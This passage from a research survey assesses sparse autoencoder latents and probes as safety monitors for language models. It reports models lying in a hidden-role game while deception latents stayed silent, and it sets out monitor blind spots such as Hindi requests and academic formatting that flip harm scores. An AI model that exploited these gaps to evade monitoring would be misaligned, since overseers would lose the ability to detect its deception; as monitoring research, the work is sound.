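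When two features rarely occur together, the latent for one can tilt away from the other, which can cause misses. If the "phishing" latent contains −0.29 of "poetry", a phishing message in verse with a "poetry" strength of 2 scores 0.96 − 0.58 = 0.38, which is below the threshold.

In the toy experiments, a strong enough sparsity penalty removed the positive tilt if the correlation was weak, because the tilt made the latent fire more often. It didn't remove the negative tilt, which never makes a latent fire more often. A sparser dictionary may therefore have fewer false alarms from hedging but just as many misses.

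To look for hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had included components of missing features, they should lose those components once the new latents represented those features. They compared the result with the same SAE trained for just as long without new latents. On Gemma-2-2B, the effect was strongest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried. In one example, the new latent tracked stylesheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most tracked "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link them. The method measures how far the latents' directions move, not how many alarms would be wrong.

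| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Training favours fewer or smaller scores | Too few latents to rebuild every feature |
| Relation between the features | One never occurs without the other | Any correlation, positive or negative |
| Effect of a larger dictionary | More absorption | Less hedging |
| Errors | Misses | False alarms from features that accompany the target, misses from features that rarely do |

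A larger dictionary reduces one problem but worsens the other, so an operator can't remove both by changing its size. L0 is also hard to set, because the right value depends on the true number of active features, which is unknown for a real model. In toy experiments, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that when L0 was below that number, SAEs mixed correlated features, which affected every latent. When L0 was above it, SAEs also mixed features, but many latents remained correct.

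As with interference, some errors appear only when concepts are combined. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compared the latents that fired on pairs of artificial features with those that fired on each feature alone. The pairs rarely activated extra latents, but some latents that should have fired did not. Hedging is a plausible cause, since one feature's negative component in a latent can cancel the other's contribution. The problem was milder with 50 or 100 features than with 10.

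### A test with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so it's often unclear whether a latent missed its concept or had the wrong label. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. These activations satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by construction.

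The data resemble language in several ways. A few features are common and most are rare, with target frequencies between 40% and 0.05%, and about 34 are present at once. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to hierarchies, in which a narrow feature appears only with its parent, as "golden retriever" would appear only with "dog". Features with the same parent never appear together, and features across the whole set are weakly correlated. On average, a feature's largest overlap with any other is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would need a billion features to reach that level of overlap.

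They trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 latents. This was fewer than the number of features in the model, because that is probably true of real dictionaries too. They matched each latent to the feature whose direction was closest to the latent's output direction, and counted any score above zero as a detection. The best type, a Matryoshka SAE (a remedy discussed later), reached an average F1 of about 0.88. A latent with precision and recall both at 0.88 would miss 12% of the cases where its feature is present, and 12% of its detections would be false.

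Raising L0 increased recall but reduced precision. Similarly, Gemma Scope's first-letter latents tended to have higher recall and lower precision in dictionaries with more active latents. No dictionary in either experiment matched a supervised linear probe.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic-regression probe on the artificial data for each of the 4,096 most common features. The probes averaged 98.0% precision, 96.8% recall, an F1 of 0.974 and an AUROC of 0.9999.

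The probes and the latents both take inner products with the same activations, so overlap between features doesn't explain why the latents did worse. For the features tested, overlap can account for at most the 0.026 by which the probes fell short of a perfect F1. The further gap of about 0.09 between the probes and the latents comes from the dictionaries' directions and thresholds.

The comparison favours the probes, though, because they had labels and the researchers tuned each probe's threshold to maximise its F1, while the latents used a fixed threshold of zero. The latents also didn't necessarily match the same 4,096 features. Tuning a latent's threshold on labelled examples might close part of the gap.

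Overlap between features mattered more when the target could be weak. In a further experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the variation in each feature's strength, and F1 fell for every type of SAE because, they explain, a weak target is hard to distinguish from interference. Stronger correlations between features reduced F1 only slightly.

The benchmark leaves out features that don't correspond to a single direction, and its hierarchies and correlations are simpler than those in language. Its designers also had to guess how many features a model has and how strongly they are related. The latents are matched to features by geometry, so there are no human labels that could be wrong. The score of 0.88 is therefore not an estimate for real monitors. But the experiment shows that latents can be poor detectors even if every feature has its own direction, so the failures of real SAEs don't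 have to come from features that lack a single direction.

### Latents that miss similar texts

The texts that activate a latent can suggest a clear concept, but they don't show how often the latent fails to respond to that concept. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures this for a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million latents. For each latent, the researchers collected 15 excerpts that activated it, mostly those that did so most strongly, and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts. The latent's *sensitivity* is the share of these new texts that activate it. GPT-4.1-mini was given the excerpts but no label for the latent, so a bad label couldn't cause a low score.

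Most latents did well, but of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on at most a fifth. Chance may explain some of the 82, because a latent that fires on 70% of similar texts has a 15% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten. It has only a 0.2% chance of firing on two or fewer, so chance can't explain many of the 23.

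The new texts might also have failed to express the concept. To check this, Tian and colleagues had raters who did not know where each text came from compare 102 texts with a latent's activating excerpts. Of the 62 new texts that had not activated the latent, the raters judged 79% "indistinguishable" from the excerpts and only one unrelated. They judged 83% of the texts that had activated it indistinguishable. The sample is small, but it suggests that the failures were usually due to the latents rather than the texts.

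Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity. The average was between 0.92 and 0.94 for Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Seven other types of SAE showed the same trend. Absorption also gets worse with size, so it may be part of the reason.

These averages are probably too optimistic for a monitor. The study included only latents that had at least 15 activating excerpts in 2 million tokens and still fired on nearly all of those excerpts after shortening. These criteria excluded 79% of the latents in the million-latent dictionaries, and would exclude any latent that fires less than about once in 130,000 tokens. Many latents for dangerous requests may fire that rarely.

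High sensitivity doesn't guarantee high recall either. The language model writes the new texts to resemble those that already activate the latent, so they may not include the cases the latent misses. If a "fraud" latent never fires on insurance fraud, the excerpts that activate it contain none, and the language model may not write any.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained Top-K SAEs on GPT-2 and checked whether latents active on a text stayed active when it was paraphrased. For latents active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k, the number of latents active at once, rose from 32 to 128. Dictionary size made almost no difference. By contrast, Tian and colleagues had found lower sensitivity in larger dictionaries and slightly higher sensitivity when more latents were active.

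The two studies count different activations, which may explain the conflict. Huang and colleagues counted every latent active on the original text, including those just above the cut-off, while Tian and colleagues mostly used each latent's strongest excerpts. A larger k lets weaker latents into the active set. The latents closest to the cut-off became inactive after 94.1% of rewordings, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it. The studies also used different models, and the GPT-2 dictionaries were much smaller.

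Top-K sets a latent to zero if enough other latents score higher, even when the latent's own score hasn't changed. The latent can therefore miss its target for a reason unrelated to overlapping directions. A monitor can avoid this by reading the latent's score before the selection step, but its threshold would then need retesting, because some of the low scores that Top-K removes come from harmless text.

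### Deception latents that stayed silent

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested latents labelled as deception on lies that language models told in a game adapted from *Secret Hitler*, in which players have hidden political loyalties. The model receives a written history of five rounds and plays the secret Fascist leader, who wins if elected president. Two other players then ask whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying in speeches but nobody enforces them, and the prompt instructs the model to play ruthlessly to win. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

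For Gemma 2, the researchers looked up Gemma Scope latents with relevant automatic labels and checked whether they fired during the lies. Four were inactive in most examples: those labeled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts". They were also inactive on selected examples from an earlier experiment, in which a simulated stockbroker hid its insider trading. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions fired reliably.

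That last latent may not be a useful lie detector. The game's rules and history are full of secret roles and hidden agendas, so the latent might fire just as often when the model tells the truth. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how often it fired on honest answers, or how often each latent fired on lies. They call the work preliminary and say they ran few trials.

They also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by turning latents in Goodfire's SAE up or down. They adjusted more than 100 hand-picked latents, many with labels related to deception, but the model almost always still lied. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented a lie but made the text much less coherent. In contrast, suppressing a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them.

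### Wrong label, insensitive latent or missing feature?

One explanation is that the labels were wrong, or at least too broad. Automatic labels describe the texts that activate a latent most strongly, as they do for neurons. Those texts may be *about* deception, such as a news report on a politician's false claims. The sentence "I am a Liberal" does not mention deception and is a lie only because of the speaker's secret role, so a latent that detects discussions of lying should not fire on it. The "misinformation in news contexts" latent should not fire on a game either, even if its label was accurate.

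Some evidence suggests that such labels aren't meaningless. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) also adjusted deception-related latents in Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. On a test of truthfulness, the model averaged 0.44 with the latents suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. DeLeeuw and colleagues had turned one of these latents, labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", both down and up without preventing lies. The latents may influence some false statements but not others. However, both experiments changed latents in Llama, so they provide little evidence about whether the four Gemma latents had accurate labels. A latent can also affect an answer without being a good detector.

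The labels may also have been right but the latents insensitive. A narrower latent, perhaps one for bluffing in games, could have absorbed the broader "deception" feature. Ordinary insensitivity is a less convincing explanation for four failures at once. If each latent had the 6% chance that Tian and colleagues found of firing on at most half of similar texts, and the failures were independent, all four would fail together about once in 70,000 cases. The failures may not be independent, though, because a single absorbing latent could affect all four.

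The third explanation is that the model wasn't using a general deception feature. A model instructed to win a game may choose "I am a Liberal" as the best move, much as it would choose a move in chess. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the easiest case for a detector as a model with a feature that is active whenever it lies. It contrasts this with a model that looks up stored answers, whose lies would have nothing in common for a detector to find. Language models aren't lookup tables, and the probe by von Klinski and colleagues that separated true from false answers in role-play suggests that they often represent whether a statement is true. But a model could represent that without representing an intent to deceive. The model could also have had a deception feature for which the dictionary contained no latent.

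The four Gemma latents most likely seem to have had labels that were too broad, because this explanation requires no unusual failure of the dictionary or the model. Researchers could test it by running the same game with different secret roles for the model, so that "I am a Liberal" is sometimes true and sometimes a lie. They could then train a linear probe on some of the games and test it on others with different wording and team names. If the probe detected the lies but the latents didn't fire, the model's activations would contain the information, and the problem would be in the latents or their labels. Testing the latents on news reports and stories about liars would help show which. If the probe also failed, the layer might not represent these lies along any single direction, and a better label or a larger dictionary wouldn't help.

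## Do detectors built from many dictionary features beat plain probes?

A classifier that combines many latents can catch cases that a single latent misses, but it rarely beats a well-designed probe on the raw activations. Some studies have found an advantage for latents, mostly when the latent classifier could use every token and the plain probe could use only the last token. Latents let a developer see what a classifier relies on, though plain probes have often led researchers to the same discoveries.

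### What latents could add

The probe that confused harmful requests with commands had the direction (1, 2), which mixed both features. In a real model, the direction would have thousands of entries, and a developer couldn't see the mixture by looking at them. If a dictionary has one latent for "harmful" and another for "command", a classifier on these latents gives each its own weight, so the developer can see that "command" contributes to alarms and remove that latent from the classifier.

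Latents might also help when labels are scarce or wrong. If only a few concepts matter for the target, a classifier limited to a few latents is less able to fit chance patterns in its training data.

Such a classifier can still pick the wrong latents. In the commands example, the "harmful" latent scores 1 on every harmful training text and the "command" latent scores 2, while both score 0 on harmless ones. Raising the classifier's score by 1 on the harmful texts takes a weight of 1 on "harmful" but only 0.5 on "command". A penalty on the total size of the weights therefore favours "command", and the classifier will flag harmless commands until someone reads the latents' labels and corrects it.

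An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they contain no information that the activation lacks. Among tokens that activate the same latents, the score of a linear classifier on those latents is a linear function of the activation, just like a probe's. The classifier is more flexible than a probe only because it can use a different direction for each set of active latents, but it loses any information the dictionary fails to represent.

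### How to build such a detector

The developer runs the model on labelled texts and passes each token's activation through the SAE, which gives every latent a score at every token. The developer then combines each latent's scores into one score for the whole text, usually by taking the highest.

Taking the highest score across tokens suits latents, since a concept can matter even if it appears only once, but it doesn't suit single entries of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. It also makes rare errors matter more, because a latent that fires wrongly on one token gets a high score for the whole text.

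Most latents are unrelated to the target, so the developer keeps those whose average pooled score differs most between target texts and harmless ones. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, kept 16 or 128 latents, and other researchers have kept about 1,000.

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) points out that this rule can rank a latent with large scores above one that separates the groups better. Suppose one latent scores 40 in 30% of target texts and 25% of harmless ones, and another scores 1 in 90% of target texts and no harmless ones. The averages differ by 2 for the first latent and 0.9 for the second, so the rule ranks the first higher. The problem matters less when the developer keeps many latents, because the second is probably kept too.

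Finally, the developer fits a logistic regression, usually with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. The detector's score is

score = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + vₖzₖ + c,

where zᵢ is the pooled score of latent i, vᵢ is its weight, and c is a constant. To explain an alarm, the operator lists the largest terms vᵢzᵢ with the labels of their latents.

### Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous biology

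Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, October 2024). They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on other synthetic sets and a human-written one. They used SAEs for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3 Sonnet, and included extra biology text in the SAEs' training data.

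When each prompt was scored by its highest-scoring token, latents did about as well as raw activations or slightly better on the synthetic prompts, but slightly worse on the human-written ones. Latents had their largest advantage on synthetic prompts in other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, or in base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. On these prompts, the AUROC was 0.96 for latents and 0.90 for raw activations, which means latents misordered 4% of pairs and raw activations misordered 10%.

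Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat these results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting. One of their checks suggests that the dictionary missed useful information. They trained a classifier on the *residual*, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and it performed about as well as the classifiers on latents and on raw activations. They suggest that the penalty on latents' scores makes those scores too small, leaving part of each feature in the residual.

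### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether detectors built from dictionary features beat plain probes on 113 classification tasks, including identifying front-page headlines and judging grammar. They used Gemma-2-9B with the public Gemma Scope dictionaries, and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

Testing many SAEs makes it easy to find one that seems to win by chance. If ten classifiers are equally good and each measured AUROC has a random error of about 0.01, the best of the ten will look about 0.015 better than it is. The researchers avoided this bias by choosing the best method for each task on validation data and then measuring it on separate test data. They did this once with only plain methods, such as logistic regression and small neural networks, and once with latent classifiers added.

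With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose a latent classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried four harder conditions:

| Condition | What they varied | Result for latents |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average gain |
| Unbalanced data | 5% to 95% target cases | no average gain |
| Wrong labels | up to half the training labels flipped | no average gain |
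| Changed inputs | eight tasks with altered test texts, such as translations | often worse than logistic regression |

These classifiers used only the last token of each text, whereas Anthropic's best latent classifiers had used all of them. To see whether this explained the difference, Kantamneni and colleagues pooled latents over all tokens on 60 of the tasks. They also built a stronger plain probe, which learns two directions, q and v. At each token t, it uses q to decide how much the token counts and v to read the target:

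score = Σ αₜ(v · hₜ), where the weights αₜ are proportional to exp(q · hₜ) and add up to 1.

| Latent classifier | Plain baseline | Share of tasks where latents won |
|---|---|---|
| last token | last token | 2.2% |
| all tokens | last token | 19.6% |
| better of the two on validation data | last token or learned weighting, whichever was better on validation data | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent advantage from pooling therefore disappeared once the plain probe could use the whole text too. Anthropic's plain classifiers also pooled over tokens, but they took the highest value of each entry, a method that worked poorly when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cautions against attributing every disagreement between studies to pooling, because the studies also differ in their latents, classifiers and baselines.

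### Prompts and changed inputs

Tillman and Mossing (2025), working at OpenAI, got a more favourable result in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They trained an SAE with 512,000 latents on GPT-4o and tested classifiers for harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Classifiers that kept 1,000 latents worked best, though ten latents were competitive for harassment when training data was plentiful.

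Latents pooled over all tokens generally beat a plain probe on the last token. Sentiment was an exception when there were few training examples. A model may already summarise a review's sentiment at its last token, in which case the other tokens mostly add noise. Tillman and Mossing also tried taking the highest value of each entry in the raw activations across tokens, which didn't help. They didn't test a probe with learned token weights, so their results don't establish that latents would beat the strongest plain baseline.

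The method that needed the least training data used no latents. The researchers added a question to the end of the text, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a plain probe on the last token of the combined prompt. The question presumably makes the model gather the relevant information at that token. This method requires running the model again on the text and question, while a latent classifier reuses the original activations. Evaluating 1,000 latents takes about a thousand times as much computation as a linear probe, but still far less than running a large model again.

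Latents were less reliable than plain probes on new kinds of input. Tillman and Mossing compared classifiers that did equally well on familiar texts, and in two of four comparisons the latent classifiers did worse on unfamiliar ones. Latent classifiers trained on English did poorly on other languages. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in March 2025 that latents also did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. The team gave basic SAE research a lower priority partly because of this result.

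Kantamneni and colleagues describe a latent that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. A classifier trained on English examples can therefore select latents that work only in English, even if the model represents the concept in both languages.

This makes Anthropic's result on translated prompts surprising. The results may differ because Anthropic trained its dictionary on a lot of biology text, possibly producing biology latents that work across languages, while Tillman and Mossing didn't train theirs on text related to their tasks. Anthropic's plain baseline may also have been weak.

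Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes detectors for personal information in a commercial AI product. It reports that latent classifiers trained on synthetic data worked much better on real data than other probes did. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. Latents may still suit some targets, and an operator with real examples can test both methods.

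### Detectors for AI-written text

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 610,000 documents to distinguish AI-written from human text, then tested them on unfamiliar inputs. They took the usual approach of fine-tuning a whole language model, Gemma-2-2B, and compared it with logistic regressions on sparse autoencoder latents from four layers. They kept only latents whose written labels predicted their activations well.

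The table shows recall at a 5% false-alarm rate. The training documents came from the COLING collection, and RAID is a separate benchmark.

| Detector | Familiar text (COLING) | New text (COLING) | New text (RAID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 98.9% | 53.2% | 74.9% |
| Latents of the fine-tuned model | 96.7% | 49.1% | 64.5% |
| Latents of the original model | 81.4% | 89.2% | 84.4% |

Detectors built on the original model's latents did much better on new text than the fine-tuned model. But detectors built on the fine-tuned model's latents did no better than the fine-tuned model itself, so using latents wasn't enough to make a detector generalise. The advantage seems to come from leaving the language model unchanged. A plain probe on the original model's activations might have generalised just as well, but Dugan and colleagues didn't include one.

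### Very large activations and better dictionaries

Poor results with latents might come from badly trained dictionaries, and there was new reason to suspect this in November 2026. In many models, a few entries of the activation take enormous values on a few tokens, often including the first. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction can then account for 70% to 99.9% of the activations' variance.

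An SAE can rebuild this direction in many ways. Suppose the activation is (100, 0). One latent with the direction (1, 0) and a score of 100 rebuilds it. So do two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) and scores of about 83, because their second coordinates cancel. A Top-K SAE limits the number of active latents but not the size of their scores, so training does little to favor the single latent. If a researcher removes one of the two latents, the other leaves an error of 67 in the second coordinate. The removed latent therefore seems very important to the model, although another training run might not produce it.

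In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 latents had no close match in a second dictionary trained from a different random start. The large direction also makes dictionaries look more complete than they are. If it holds 99.9% of the variance, a dictionary that reconstructs it perfectly but captures only half of the remaining variance still explains 99.95% of the total. One dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

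Delisle and Tan fixed this by removing the direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the rebuilt activation. The most important latents then recurred much more reliably, but detection hardly changed. In classifiers trained on 20 latents for four tasks, including sentiment and news topics, the fix changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in each of eight models. Accuracy was 74% to 81% with 20 latents, 78% to 84% with 100, and 79% to 86% with a plain probe on the whole activation. The plain probe beat the 100-latent classifiers in all eight models.

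The effect on detection was probably small because the classifiers didn't use the distorted ranking. Delisle and Tan chose latents by how much information their firing gave about the correct label, and the large direction gave little. The distortion could matter much more to a developer who chose which latents to monitor by their apparent importance to the model. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries were fairly small, with about 2,000 to 33,000 latents, so larger ones might narrow the gap to plain probes.

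Other improvements have brought only modest gains. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend that wasn't statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by two of the same researchers, warns that a dictionary that reconstructs activations more accurately may not be better for detection.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the SAE's one-step encoder with a non-linear decoder that searches for a sparse combination of directions. On eight datasets with Gemma-2-2B, classifiers trained on the decoder's scores beat those trained on ordinary Top-K latents by an average of 1.2 percentage points, and plain probes by 0.2. The gain over Top-K latents is evidence that the one-step encoder loses useful information, but a 0.2-point gain over plain probes would rarely justify running a search at every token.

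### Does a better dictionary have to make a better classifier?

Discussing the Google DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that such tests are weak evidence of SAE quality, because even if a dictionary split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a classifier on a few of its latents might not generalise better than a plain probe. He thinks a fairer test would have people choose which latents a classifier may use, based on their understanding of those latents.

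Neel Nanda, who worked on both the Google DeepMind study and the one with 113 datasets, replied that a large gap still counts against SAEs because it suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts. Both arguments have some merit. Even a perfect dictionary might only match a plain probe, so a tie would be weak evidence against SAEs. But latents have often done worse than plain probes, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test with known features shows that imperfect dictionaries can cause this.

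Kantamneni and colleagues ran a small version of the test that Marks proposes, using a language model instead of people to rank eight latents by how relevant their labels were to the task. On two tasks with changed inputs, keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the changed inputs, because the relevant latents, such as the one for "living room", also failed on the new texts.

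### Reading the latents behind an alarm

Inspecting the latents in Anthropic's latent classifier exposed a weakness that the plain classifier shared. A latent for academic formatting instructions, such as word counts and italics, strongly lowered the harm score. In the synthetic training data, such instructions appeared mostly in harmless prompts. Adding similar instructions to 300 harmful prompts made both classifiers rate almost all of them as harmless.

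Bricken and colleagues also looked for shortcuts by inspecting single entries of the raw activation, and the phrases they found had little effect. This is a weak comparison because single entries of the residual stream have no special meaning. A better method is to run the whole plain probe over a large collection of text and read the passages where it scores highest.

Kantamneni and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find a shortcut in a dataset of human and AI-written text. A latent that fired mostly on punctuation separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82, which led them to notice that the AI texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones often ended in a space. The plain probe also scored highest on punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text, so they could have found the same shortcut without an SAE. Both a latent and a plain probe also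 exposed wrong labels in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

Latents are more convenient when a classifier uses several shortcuts at once, because each can appear as a separate term in the score. In a detector for AI-written peer reviews, Dugan and colleagues found a latent for double colons after bold headings. It fired on 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. This latent could be useful for detecting GPT-4o reviews, but it may be a misleading shortcut if the target is any AI-written review.

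Such explanations depend on the accuracy of the latents' labels. Dugan and colleagues had a language model rewrite texts to remove one labelled property at a time, and compared the change in the detector's score with the latent's usual contribution. The correlation was about 0.8 for peer reviews but only 0.41 to 0.62 for general text. In an informal check of some labels, about half described exactly when the latent fired, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

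Marks thinks latents are most useful when a developer knows about a shortcut but can't collect examples that separate it from the target, because the developer could use latents to remove the shortcut without such examples. Marks and colleagues had earlier used this method to remove gender cues from a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. A less obvious shortcut might be harder to remove from the text, but researchers would have to find one and compare the methods on it.

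### Finding risks that nobody has labelled

A plain probe needs labelled examples of its target, while an SAE can suggest targets that the developer hadn't considered. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a catalogue of 1,758 safety-related latents in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, covering pornography, politics, violence and terror. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a risky concept was present, kept the latents that fired mainly on the risky version, and used a language model to write a label for each.

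Reducing interference between latents can leave an operator with fewer useful ones. The output directions overlapped least when about 500 latents could be active at once, but that setting produced 775 safety-related latents, compared with 1,160 when the limit was 200. Weng and colleagues suggest that dictionaries with more active latents devote fewer of them to rare subjects, including safety-related ones.

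The labels give only a rough idea of when a latent fires. With the best of three labelling models, activations predicted from the labels had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real ones. The latents also miss some cases. In a test of 20 sites, three latents tracked adult websites well but hardly responded to OnlyFans, even though the model confidently identified it as an adult site.

A single latent can also miss a harmful request when the language changes. When Weng and colleagues gave the model a request involving child exploitation in English, a latent for exploitation and trafficking reached 0.62, and the model refused. With the same request in Hindi, that latent stayed at zero and the model gave a harmful answer, so a monitor on this latent alone would have missed it. A second latent on the same theme fell only from 0.42 to 0.34, so a detector that combined the two might still have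 raised an alarm.

Weng and colleagues' main experiments don't compare the catalogue with plain probes. A developer can also combine the two methods by using the latents to find examples of an overlooked risk, labelling them, and training a plain probe on them. But these examples will leave out whatever the latents miss, so the developer would still need to add others, such as requests in Hindi, from another source.

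## What error rates do monitors reach at thresholds an operator can afford?

In published tests, monitors with an AUROC above 0.9 often missed a quarter or more of their targets at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%. Many operators need a far lower false-alarm rate than that, which is why Anthropic has a second model check a probe's alarms before blocking anything. These error rates combine every cause of error, including overlap, confounding, distribution shift and badly set thresholds, so they don't show how much overlap alone contributes.

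### Rare targets and the AUROC

Suppose an operator receives a million requests, of which 10 are harmful, and runs a monitor with 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The monitor catches 9 of the harmful requests and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million.

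The number of false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on what an alarm triggers. If a person spends five minutes on each one, 1,000 alarms take 83 hours. A second model can check them much more cheaply, so a monitor that only flags requests for that model can have a far higher false-alarm rate than one that blocks requests itself.

A monitor's AUROC doesn't show how many harmful requests it catches at a low false-alarm rate. For example, two monitors can both have an AUROC of 0.95. Monitor A scores 5% of harmless requests above every harmful one and the other 95% below every harmful one. Monitor B scores 90% of harmful requests above every harmless one and scatters the other 10% at random among the harmless ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, monitor A catches no harmful requests and monitor B catches about 90% of them.

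AUROC is the area under a curve of recall against the false-alarm rate, and false-alarm rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that curve's width. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore put the false-alarm rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, which gives rates between 0.1% and 1% as much weight as rates between 1% and 10%. They preferred this to recall at a single false-alarm rate, which they found too noisy.

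### Several readings per task

A monitor usually takes more than one reading during a task, and each reading can cause a false alarm. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, over ten readings and 64% over twenty. To keep that chance at 5% over ten readings, the operator would need a false alarm rate of about 0.5% per reading.

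Readings from the same task are rarely independent. If a monitor takes ten readings per task and each has a 5% chance of triggering, the chance of at least one trigger per task is 5% if the readings always trigger together and 50% if no two ever do. Interference that persists through a passage brings the rate closer to 5%. Operators can't calculate the rate per task from the rate per reading alone, so they have to measure it on whole tasks.

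### Recall at a fixed false-alarm budget

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors the way an operator would use them. Gao chose each threshold on one set of harmless cases, aiming for a false-alarm rate of at most 5% or 10%, then measured errors on another set at the same threshold.

One test used the high-stakes requests mentioned earlier. In another, the monitor predicted whether Llama-3.2-3B was about to refuse a request. The third used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent reads a document or message that contains planted instructions. The monitor predicted whether the agent, Qwen2.5-7B, would carry out those instructions, based on the agent's activations just before its next action.

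Gao compared monitors that used activations, visible text, or both. The text monitors used word patterns and, except in the high-stakes test, predictions from a 14-billion-parameter language model.

| Test and monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% budget | Recall, 5% budget | False alarms, 10% budget | Recall, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 38% | 5.0% | 67% |
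| High-stakes requests, activations | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50% | 2.0% | 65% |
| High-stakes requests, both | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusals, text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61% | 11.8% | 74% |
| Refusals, activations | 0.934 | 1.8% | 72% | 8.7% | 78% |
| Refusals, both | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| Planted instructions, text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5% | 20.0% | 58% |
| Planted instructions, activations at last token | 0.803 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
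| Planted instructions, both | 0.799 | 0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |
| Planted instructions, mean activations | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |

The monitors with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, which both combined activations with text, caught 64% and 72% of their targets at the 5% budget. On high-stakes requests, the activation probe alone caught only half. Small differences in AUROC also came with large differences in recall. The combined monitor's AUROC on high-stakes requests was only 0.017 higher than the text monitor's, but it caught 26 percentage points more of the targets at the 5% budget.

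The 64% figure understates the high-stakes monitor's performance, because its actual false-alarm rate was 0.7%, far below the 5% that Gao allowed. Gao had to set the threshold cautiously because only 69 harmless cases were available for setting it. More cases would have allowed a lower threshold and probably a higher recall.

The monitor in the last row of the table had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 targets at the 5% budget, the largest gap between AUROC and usefulness in the table. Gao ran the agent ten times on each case and counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any safe attempt, and a hit if it flagged any unsafe one. The AUROC compares single attempts, but the threshold had to be higher than the highest-scoring safe attempt in almost every harmless case, which put it above the scores of all the unsafe attempts.

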